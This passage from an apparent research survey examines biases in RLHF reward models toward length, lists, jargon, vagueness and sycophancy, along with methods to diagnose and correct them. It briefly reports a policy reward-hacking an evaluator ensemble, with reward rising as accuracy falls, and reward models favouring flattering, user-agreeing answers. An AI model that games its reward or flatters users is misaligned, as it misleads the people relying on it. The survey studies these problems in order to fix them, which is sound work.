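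$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

Skew is how often the reward model picks the answer with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its pick differs from the human majority.

The reward models picked the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. People picked it about as often, and miscalibration was only about 15%. Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. The models picked the more technical answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and they picked the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, much more often than people did. They picked the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

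Miscalibration is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model and a group of people each picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time, with no relation between their choices on individual pairs, they would still disagree on only

$$2 \times 0.895 \times 0.105 \approx 19\%$$

of pairs. The low figure for structure therefore mostly reflects a shared general preference, and doesn't show that the models know when a list is appropriate. The same calculation for jargon gives 49%, so the observed disagreement of more than 50% is no better than chance.

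The human votes are also noisy. Based on the published agreement rates, the three raters were unanimous on about 32% of the jargon pairs that had a clear majority, and on 16% of the length pairs. Some of the miscalibration must come from raters who would vote differently on another day. Skew is more reliable than miscalibration because much of that noise averages out. With 91 usable jargon pairs, the human figure of 20.9% has a standard error of about 4 points, far smaller than the 27-point gap between people and models.

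LLM judges are a poor substitute for people here. Three of them picked the more sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Using them would have made a preference for flattery look normal.

### Comparing the votes with the training labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues next counted the features in 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one answer was structured, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

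Structure is the simplest case. The labels favour structured responses, people still favour them when little else differs, and the reward models score them higher. This preference in the data is not obviously a mistake.

The labels slightly favour answers with more jargon, while the new votes strongly favour those with less. One plausible reason is that jargon accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, so a labeller who picks the more knowledgeable answer will often pick the one with more jargon, even if the jargon itself is a nuisance. The rewritten pairs hold expertise roughly constant, so extra jargon no longer signals a more knowledgeable answer and counts only as a nuisance.

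The models' bias toward vague answers is harder to explain. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new votes, so the labels don't favour vague answers enough to account for the bias. The remaining possible sources are the base models, extrapolation, or some other feature that the vague answers share. That feature may be structure, which these reward models strongly favour. In the published sample pair, the vague answer is laid out under a series of short headings.

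Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate weak patterns in their training data. The difference in sign supports this conclusion, but the size of the reward model's correlation is weaker evidence. If two responses differ only in one feature, any positive bonus for that feature decides which one the model prefers, so the 89.5% skew for structure is compatible with no exaggeration. Detecting exaggeration would require checking whether the average score gap exceeds the bonus that the labels imply, which for structure is $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$.

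### Preferences nobody thought to look for

These tests require someone to suspect a feature first. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search for features automatically. They convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, expresses the difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model describes each feature based on examples, and the researchers keep only the descriptions that predict where the feature occurs.

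The 32 features show what a dataset can measure. If the two answers in a pair never differ in some respect, the labels can't express a preference about it, and a reward model's behaviour there must come from something other than the labels. To find which features the labels reward, Movva and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression for each feature, controlling for the difference in word count. They did this for seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results. HH-RLHF is a dataset from Anthropic, while PRISM and Community Alignment were designed to capture the views of varied groups of people.

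| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Few people would have thought to test for the last of these, a preference against responses that mention sustainability. About three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts where responses mentioned it. The labels may be sensible, but a reward model trained on them could learn to penalise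 mentions of sustainability even when a user asks how to reduce their carbon footprint.

Some preferences also reverse between datasets. Arena users like an informal tone and PRISM annotators dislike it, so if a developer mixes the two datasets, their proportions may determine whether the reward model scores informal responses higher or lower.

The regression finds correlations, so it cannot show that labellers were reacting to the feature. Movva and colleagues also reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the safe answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, where guessing would give 25%. With the reversed labels, it chose the safe answer 46.2% of the time, and its other scores barely changed.

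Another approach is to ask a language model why one answer scored higher than another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations by adding the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, compared with 38–48% for explainers trained on the results of such tests. The study rewrote each answer only once, so rewriting errors may have caused some correct explanations to fail. Even so, a plausible explanation needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

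### Retraining on different parts of the data

A preference that a reward model applies to new comparisons matters more than one it has merely memorised. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training 25 reward models on PRISM and another 25 on Community Alignment, all from the same small Llama model. Each run left out about a fifth of the users, so every comparison was in the training data of 20 runs and missing from five. With $\bar p$ for the average probability that the reward models gave to the recorded choice,

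$$\text{memorisation} = \bar p_{\text{seen}} - \bar p_{\text{unseen}}.$$

Suppose a short, correct answer beat a long one. If models trained on this pair give that result a probability of 0.9, and models trained without it give 0.4, memorisation is the difference, 0.5. The models' general rule predicts the wrong winner, so they get this pair right only by learning it individually.

Verhoeven and colleagues found this pattern for length and complexity. The models did well on unseen comparisons when the longer answer had won and poorly when it had lost. All 25 models trained on a dataset started from the same base model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the base model. But the preference persisted across 25 different samples of users, so it isn't an accident of one sample, and averaging the models would not remove it.

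In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which of 21 language models had written the answers. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of the models people usually preferred, and had to memorise the cases where one of those models lost. Judging by style is often right, because the reward models' ranking of the 21 models closely matched the users' ranking. It fails when a usually weaker model writes the better answer. In Community Alignment, a single language model wrote all the answers, so the reward models could not learn this shortcut there. The five public reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also favoured the styles of particular models.

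In Community Alignment, the reward models did poorly on unseen comparisons from users with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no notable difference in their English or topics. The researchers infer that the models had memorised traces of how the data were collected. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that these users had different tastes from the majority or chose less consistently. Models trained mostly on other people would then predict these users' choices badly and could fit them only by memorisation.

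Verhoeven and colleagues probably saw more memorisation than occurs in normal use, because they trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy on unseen comparisons peaked after one. They also had trouble reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues report, and several of the features they found had nearly identical descriptions, so it's safer to treat automatically discovered features as leads.

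### A procedure

Together, these methods suggest an order of work, starting from a set of counterfactual pairs for the suspected feature.

1. Vary the seed and the sample of training data, and measure the average score gap on the pairs each time.
2. Vary the base model while keeping the training data fixed, as Christian and colleagues did with Llama and Gemma.
3. Count how often the feature wins in the training data when only one of the two answers has it, allowing for length and other obvious companions.
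4. Ask people to vote on the counterfactual pairs, without showing them the scores.
5. Add more labels of the same kind and see whether the gap shrinks.
6. Retrain with the feature balanced, so that it no longer predicts the label, or with its direction reversed.

The first two steps divide the gap into parts. For base model $k$ and training run $s$, write

$$\text{gap}_{ks} = \mu + a_k + e_{ks}.$$

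The spread of $e$ between runs is model variance, and the differences between the $a_k$ are base-model effects. Every model shares the remaining term, $\mu$. If the feature wins a fraction $p$ of otherwise equal comparisons in the training data, the labels account for $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ of $\mu$. A large remainder suggests extrapolation or a tendency common to all the base models.

| Result | Likely source | Check first |
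|---|---|---|
| The gap changes from run to run | Model variance | Whether the runs used different samples or only different seeds |
| Runs agree, but base models differ, and more labels narrow the difference | Base-model effect | Whether training settings were identical |
| All models share the gap, the labels favour the feature, and new votes on isolated pairs don't | Data-level bias from the choice of comparisons | Whether the new raters resemble the original labellers |
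| All models share the gap, and both the labels and the new votes favour the feature | Labellers' own taste, or a real merit | Evidence other than preference, such as correctness |
| All models share the gap, but only on answers unlike the training data, where the labels show no such preference | Shared extrapolation | Whether a tilt too small to count could explain it |
| All models share the gap on ordinary answers too, but the labels don't favour the feature | A tendency common to the base models, or an unnoticed companion feature | Whether the rewrites changed something else |

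The sixth step tests the diagnosis, but balancing the data and adding reversed pairs support different conclusions. If a preference disappears once the data are balanced so that the feature no longer predicts the label, the original labels were probably needed to produce it. Adding reversed pairs can overcome a preference from any source, including the base model, so success shows only that labels can control the preference. Similarly, adding formatted pairs to create a preference, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows only that labels can produce one.

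### Jargon as an example

The published results on jargon cover several of these steps. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not vary the seed. They included two base-model families, Gemma and Llama, trained on one dataset, but they report the average of the four models, which would hide a difference between the families. A developer would begin by varying the seed and comparing the two families separately.

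The win rate in the training data is 54.4%, which implies a bonus of about 0.18. This estimate is imprecise. If 500 of the 2,500 comparisons differed in jargon, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and 54.4% would be only two standard errors above an even split. Counting technical and non-technical questions separately would also help, because the labels may favour jargon only on technical ones.

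In the new votes, a majority of three raters chose the jargon 20.9% of the time, which is what would happen if each rater independently chose it about 30% of the time. That individual rate corresponds to a penalty of about 0.85 for jargon, whereas the labels imply a small bonus. These results best fit the third row of the table, in which the labels reward jargon because of other features that tend to appear with it.

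Another possible explanation is that the original labellers knew more about the subjects and really preferred technical language. One group of raters could settle this by judging both a sample of the original comparisons and the rewritten pairs. If they favour jargon in the first set and reject it in the second, the difference lies in the comparisons and not in the raters.

More labels of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.18 more precise, but they wouldn't make it negative. Balancing the data would bring it to about zero, but people show a dislike of jargon. Models can learn that dislike only from comparisons in which a plainer answer beats an equally good technical one. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on pairs in which the answer with added jargon lost, the models' choices moved close to people's, but this would have happened whatever the original cause.

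### Where the tests can mislead

The rewritten pairs are the weakest part of the method, because several steps depend on them. In the sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues give for length, the longer answer also contains more technical terms and recommends 30 minutes of exercise a day, which the shorter one doesn't mention. For structure, the instruction printed for the second rewrite is to remove agreeable language, which appears to be copied from the sycophancy instruction. The mistake may be only in the paper's text. If the researchers used that instruction, both answers in many pairs would have been structured, and the 89.5% would mean something else. Reading a few dozen pairs before scoring them would catch problems like these.

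New votes are useful only for features that people can judge. Raters who overlook errors in confident answers will overlook them again in counterfactual pairs, so for tone, the new votes could repeat the bias that the fourth step is meant to detect. Questions with known answers are a better test for tone.

Changing the base model reveals only biases that differ between base models. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned from large amounts of web text, and if long words are associated with good writing in that text, all three may have learned the same association. It would then be part of $\mu$ and look as if it came from the labels. A partial check is to compare the probabilities that the base models assign to the two versions of each answer before reward training.

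A gap that remains after adding more labels doesn't prove that the labels are biased either. Tien and colleagues also trained a reward model for a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm, using 52,326 comparisons labelled with the true reward. The model predicted 92.8% of test comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, against 97% for one trained on the true reward. Adding more comparisons did not solve the problem. Giving the reward model a direct signal of whether the robot had scratched the itch helped a lot, which suggests that this was hard to learn from the raw measurements.

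Finally, an error can have two sources, either of which is enough to cause it. Suppose that the labels and the base model both favour lists. Balancing only the labels, or switching only to a neutral base model, would leave a preference for lists in place, so either test alone would suggest that the thing it changed was not responsible. The remedy is to train each base model on both the original and the balanced data. If the preference disappears only when both the labels and the base model change, both were causes.

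## Changing the preference data

If a bias comes from the labels, developers can add comparisons that contradict it, change how much each comparison counts, or collect labels in a different way. These remedies change what every reward model learns, so they can correct errors that averaging leaves in place, but someone has to decide what the right preference is.

### Making the unwanted feature lose

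Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases described in the previous section. They took training comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer and the label unchanged. They then fine-tuned their four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also mixed in some ordinary comparisons.

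The models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority (miscalibration) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Benchmark accuracy hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | How often models chose it | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
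|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than the noise. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Chance could explain both increases, but overcorrection is also plausible. The models had originally chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often, so lowering those rates moved them away from the human votes. For sycophancy that may still be an improvement, because voters like sycophantic answers and their votes are therefore a poor standard for judging them.

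Added pairs can overcorrect because, like the formatting pairs in an earlier section, they do not limit how strong a preference the reward model learns. The size of the resulting penalty depends on the number of pairs, the length of training and the other data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, vagueness and jargon together, with 500 pairs for each. The models' rate of choosing jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Their rate of choosing longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%.

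### Answers to the wrong question

Counterfactual augmentation works only on features that someone has thought of. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this limitation. They assume that labels depend on how well an answer fits its prompt and on artifacts, such as length or bold text, that don't depend on the prompt. To separate the two, they add comparisons that use answers borrowed from other records. They label an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, even if the borrowed one is longer and neatly formatted, and they label two borrowed answers as a tie.

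Each record yields 14 extra comparisons, most of them very easy. Liu and colleagues kept those that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, which expanded the dataset from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million. Policies trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for policies trained with the ordinary one. The policies' length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the ties made little difference.

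Liu and colleagues also tested a planted artifact. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred training answers, and later to some of the answers available for best-of-$n$. The model trained with borrowed answers chose answers with this opening less often than the ordinary model did.

Other researchers have repeated the method. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a tenth of the data and a Bradley-Terry model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used UltraFeedback as training data. All the reward models in the table started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*.

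| Experiment | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise model | +3.5 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Lu and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | +1.3 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, pairwise model | +1.3 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | +4.3 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |

Accuracy on difficult chat questions improved in all four experiments, but safety and reasoning improved in some and worsened in others. The rule assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt, which may partly explain the safety losses. If a rejected answer helps with a harmful request, the rule still ranks it above a refusal borrowed from another record. This could train the reward model to prefer harmful answers to refusals, although safety improved in two of the experiments.

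A more basic limitation is that the method leaves the original comparisons between on-topic answers in the data, along with their tilt. Every added comparison includes at least one off-topic answer, so a sufficiently flexible reward model could give all off-topic answers the same very low score and keep the full length bonus for on-topic ones. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their data remove the influence of artifacts, but it relies on the added comparisons and does not address the tilt in the original ones. The shorter answers suggest that, in real networks, the added comparisons do reduce the length bonus for on-topic answers, at least in part.

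The method's definition of an artifact excludes sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. An answer taken from another conversation will seldom agree with this user's opinion, so the added comparisons may even train the reward model to favor agreement.

### Editing quality directly

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, adds comparisons between versions of an answer that differ in quality. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them, and Crome labels the better version as preferred. To discourage reliance on style, Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Rewrites meant to change only style appear in side experiments, not in the main version.

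Crome assumes that true quality depends only on attributes such as those the language model lists, and that this relationship would hold for other labellers. Its theoretical guarantee also requires that changing an answer's quality does not change its style. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a clearer answer may also be longer. The unrelated-question ties are meant to cancel such side effects, but they have the same weakness as the borrowed answers in RRM, because neither answer in a tie is on topic.

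The 9-billion-parameter pairwise model averaged 81.2% benchmark accuracy with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input, such as paraphrases and irrelevant added text. When a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, made the edits, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points, so about half of the advantage seems to depend on the stronger editor. That editor also determines what counts as better, so any bias it has would enter the labels and reach every ensemble member.

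### Learning from ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways an irrelevant feature can gain influence during DPO. The feature may be more common in preferred answers, or it may correlate with real quality, so that training partly rewards the feature instead of the quality. As with the length bonus, more data of the same kind will not help.

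Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in the irrelevant feature, and label each answer the winner half the time. As with PPO-M, the fix for confidence scores described earlier, the loss on these pairs is smallest when the reward model gives the feature no bonus. Ties therefore pull a bonus towards zero and can't turn it into a penalty.

Reducing a length bias with ties can take a lot of data, however. Suppose 1,000 comparisons differ only in length, and the longer answer wins 60% of them. Adding 1,000 ties of the same kind lowers the win rate to 55% and the reward model's bonus for the longer answer from 0.405 to 0.20. Getting down to 51% takes 9,000 ties in total. Adding 200 comparisons in which the shorter answer wins, instead of ties, would remove the bonus, but adding 400 would turn it into a penalty of 0.29.

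*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses reversed comparisons of this kind and weights them so that the average difference in style between winners and losers is zero. This blocks the first route but not the second, because style can still vary with content.

Choosing the ties carefully reduces the number needed. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that in a simplified model a tie's effect on training is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the current score gap between the two answers. A tie with no gap has no effect, and a gap of 4 has nearly five times the effect of a gap of 0.4. They therefore train once without ties, measure the gaps and keep the ties with the largest gaps.

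In one experiment, a small Llama model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, went with the better hotel in training and with the worse one in the test. The model chose correctly 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a similar experiment with emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers could build reliable ties because they controlled the irrelevant features in both tasks. Doing the same for ordinary preference data remains an open problem.

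Someone also has to judge that the two answers are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this work, describes a labeller who can see only how good an answer looks after careful inspection. Ties from that labeller can remove errors that come from a hasty look, but not those that survive careful inspection. Ties are also unsuitable when a feature, such as jargon, should count against an answer.

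### Weighting the comparisons

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* keeps the existing comparisons but uses a small trusted dataset to learn how much weight to give each one. All weights start equal. After some training, the method calculates how a slight change in each weight would have affected the error on the trusted data. It then adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced this error, and repeats the process.

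The main experiment used about 156,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The trusted data were comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified raters or automatic checks. On held-out comparisons of the same kind, an ordinary reward model had a loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. With learned weights, the loss was 0.557. Adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human ones did not improve on the human labels alone when all labels counted equally, but with learned weights the mixture did best.

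In principle, weighting the comparisons can remove a preference for length even if all the labellers share it. If the longer answer wins 60 of 100 otherwise equal comparisons, counting each win for the shorter answer one and a half times restores an even split. The method would find such weights only if the trusted data lacked the bias. Another experiment used a curated set of Arena votes as its trusted data, and those votes could reflect the same preferences as the rest.

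The study also tested simpler methods, which estimate each comparison's usefulness and discard the lowest-scoring ones. These methods can make the problem worse. When they kept only a small fraction of the data, the remaining preferences leaned towards longer answers.

### Changing how people label

In the 2024 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that format bias seems weaker in UltraFeedback because its labellers rated accuracy, helpfulness and other qualities separately, which might have made them pay less attention to formatting. The paper's table gives little support for a weaker bias toward lists. Lists appear in 34.2% of UltraFeedback's preferred answers and 23.3% of its rejected ones, a wider gap than the 38.8% and 31.7% in Arena's human votes.

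The next table converts these shares into estimated win rates for pairs in which only one answer has the feature. It makes the same independence assumption as the section on formatting. The 2025 version of the paper revised some of the counts.

| Dataset | Labels | Lists, 2024 | Lists, 2025 | Bold, 2024 | Bold, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users' overall preference | 58% | 58% | 63% | 63% |
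| AlpacaEval | GPT-4's overall preference | 64% | 62% | 82% | 79% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's separate ratings | 63% | 58% | 62% | 55% |

UltraFeedback is about as tilted towards lists as AlpacaEval in the first version and as Arena in the second. The evidence that separate ratings help is stronger for bold text, especially in the revised counts. But the datasets also have different prompts and answers, so a fair test would label the same pairs twice, once with separate ratings and once with an overall preference. Separate ratings don't remove the bias, since a reward model trained on UltraFeedback still strongly favoured lists. They also depend on labellers judging each quality correctly. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters marked errors separately but still missed most of those in assertive answers.

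Another option is to show labellers only pairs of equal length, so that length can't influence their choice. These length-matched pairs contain no evidence about length, so its effect on the score would depend on the base model and on how other preferences generalise. Balanced data give the reward model evidence that length earns no bonus, so mixing balanced and matched pairs may work better than using matched pairs alone, though this is an inference from the loss function and not an experimental result.

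The evidence on expert raters is indirect. Bharadwaj and colleagues served as the expert raters for the questions about vagueness. All three agreed on about 57% of the pairs with a clear majority, compared with 16–42% for crowdworkers on the other four features. But the experts knew what the study was testing, and they judged a different feature. The Arena-trained reward model's poor performance on science and mathematics also suggests that ordinary users and qualified raters reward different things, although the prompts differed too.

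The best evidence that giving raters more time and fact-checking tools helps is still the small test in the section on confident tone, where hedging barely affected human judges who had reference answers. Permission to look things up was not enough for the hurried raters in Hosking and colleagues' study. To measure the benefit for reward models, researchers would need to have the same comparisons labelled under both quick and careful conditions, then train a model on each set of labels.

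### Different data or different models?

Using several different models as evaluators does not always prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on school mathematics, using the average verdict of four evaluators as the reward. One evaluator was the policy itself, and the others came from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy may have exploited a weakness that all four shared, or a large error by one of them.

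Training reward models on different datasets can make them disagree about biases that they would share if trained on the same data. Suppose three groups of labellers each produce a dataset, and one reward model learns from each. The labels imply bonuses of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2 for lists, while all three groups give length a bonus of 0.4. Averaging the models reduces the list bonus to 0.17, and their disagreement is a warning about lists. The length bonus stays at 0.4, and there is no warning about it because the models agree.

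A single reward model trained on all three datasets would learn a bonus of about 0.16 for lists, nearly the same as the ensemble's. Most of the correction therefore comes from the variety of the data, and training separate models mainly adds the warning.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) shows that a small ensemble can preserve disagreement between labellers when fitted to the share of labellers who chose each answer. Ensembles of two to four reward models matched these shares better than any single model could if it always sided with one answer. The models within an ensemble also learned distinct preferences. This method doesn't help with a preference that all the labellers share.

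The variety of models that write the answers can also matter. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) builds preference data without a judge, using a rough ranking of language models and labeling the higher-ranked model's answer as better. When two models write all the answers, any habit of the higher-ranked one can predict the label. Using nine models rather than the average single pair improved average scores for three of the four models trained on the data.

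The members of the ensembles in earlier sections were mostly trained on the same comparisons or on random samples of one dataset. The claim that training members on different labellers' data would expose quirks particular to some labellers, but not tastes they all share, is therefore an inference. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing ensembles whose members differ in fine-tuning seed, pretraining seed, or architecture and provider, and measuring how correlated their errors are on the policy's own answers. Adding an ensemble whose members learned from different groups of labellers would test the inference.

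Arena users like an informal tone and PRISM annotators dislike it, so reward models trained on the two datasets would probably score tone differently. Longer answers tend to win in WebGPT, on technical forums, in Arena and in GPT-4's labels, so adding another group of similar labellers would probably not expose a length bias. On data in which labellers chose the less harmful answer, however, the reward model of Singhal and colleagues gave longer answers lower scores. When most labellers share a preference, asking them a different question may therefore help more than finding different labellers.

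## Correcting the reward without new labels

A developer who can't collect better comparisons can still correct the score. Most corrections subtract an estimate $c$ of what an unwanted feature contributes:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - c(x,y).$$

If every member of an ensemble gives long answers the same bonus, this subtraction can remove the shared error that averaging leaves in place. But the comparisons don't show how much of the bonus long answers deserve, so each method relies on an assumption about the bias.

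### Penalties, separate heads and calibration

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. The developer has to choose which feature to penalize and by how much, and the rate is the same for every prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 published works on reducing biases in reward models and cites a finding that one reward model's bonus for length flattened after roughly 100 tokens. A fixed rate that suits short answers would then penalize long ones too much.

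Park and colleagues (2024) add a length penalty to DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. At one setting of the drift penalty, both strengths of length penalty cut their win rate from about 56% to about 45%. At other settings, the changes were within the noise.

ODIN, a method by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), retrains the reward model on the existing labels with two output heads, one for quality and one for length. The developer discards the length head before training a policy, as in Zhang and colleagues' model for formatting. The method does not require a length penalty, but it assumes that length itself adds nothing to quality, because any reward assigned by the length head is lost.

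ODIN brought the remaining head's correlation with length close to zero, and policies trained on it scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model at the same answer length. Two later attempts by other groups were less successful. Bu and colleagues found that the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%, but the ODIN policy's answers were shorter and the comparisons were not matched for length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) got a lower win rate with ODIN than with an ordinary reward model, but their ODIN policy was also worse than its own starting point, so that run may have failed.

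Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the price from the scores. They fit a smooth curve $m$ to the average score at each length $\ell$ across a collection of answers, then subtract it:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - m(\ell(y)).$$

Calibration requires no retraining and no hand-chosen length penalty. It assumes that true quality is unrelated to length in the collection of responses; if they are related, it also removes reward earned by quality. Calibration raised benchmark accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained with calibrated rewards had length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher.

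### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers $h$ that its last layer computes before producing a score. They start with pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as a plain answer and the same answer with a hedge. The average difference between the two sets of activations, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ for the feature. They then remove that direction from every answer's activations:

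$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the removal is complete. If the score is a linear function of the activations, $r = w^\top h + b$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

Here $p^\top h$ measures how much of the feature the answer has, and $w^\top p$ is the reward the model adds per unit of the feature. The developer has to supply example pairs but doesn't have to guess this value.

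The method reduced biases related to answer length, hedging and the position of an option in a list. It narrowed the score gap between short and long correct solutions in the mathematics test described earlier, and cut the correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and answer length on *RewardBench 2* from 0.61 to 0.07. All five reward models penalised hedging less after the correction. They still scored plain answers higher on questions they judged correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The method reduced position bias in three of the models.

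Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with either the length or the position correction and did not change with the hedging correction. The formal test only ruled out a loss of five points or more, which is a lenient standard because about five points separate the top five models on that leaderboard.

Full removal can also discard useful information. In the test of whether a favoured confidence level goes with a correct judgement, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the Llama-based model's correlation stayed at 0.35. The right removal strength differs between models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

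The method did not cleanly remove sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a guess from the user. When the guess was wrong, the models still sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right.

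The likely reason is that agreement and correctness overlap in the activations. If the score depends on correctness along a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the agreement direction, removing agreement completely also removes $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the score's response to correctness. Fein and colleagues put the preference for particular models' writing styles in the same category. They argue that style is entangled with content and can affect the score in several ways that depend on the prompt, so no single direction captures it.

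In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues automate the choice of which features to correct. They train an encoder in which specific coordinates stand for named features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each feature they find the direction $C$ in which the activations vary with its coordinate, and edit the reward model's final weights:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C.$$

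Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, this is the same operation as before, with $p = C/\lVert C\rVert$ and $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. The method adds a ranking step. For each new dataset, it estimates how strongly the scores depend on each feature and how much each edit would change them, then applies the highest-ranked edits. It needs no preference labels for the new dataset, but someone still has to name the features.

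Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ by choosing the edit that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons by more than a fixed limit. If those comparisons favour long answers, removing the length bonus lowers accuracy, so the limit may stop the correction before the bonus is fully removed.

Applying several edits at once raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, averaged over five reward models. The largest gain was on a set of Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, where average accuracy rose from about 33% to 51%. A reward model that penalized attractive formatting would also score well on these votes, so the gain cannot rule out overcorrection.

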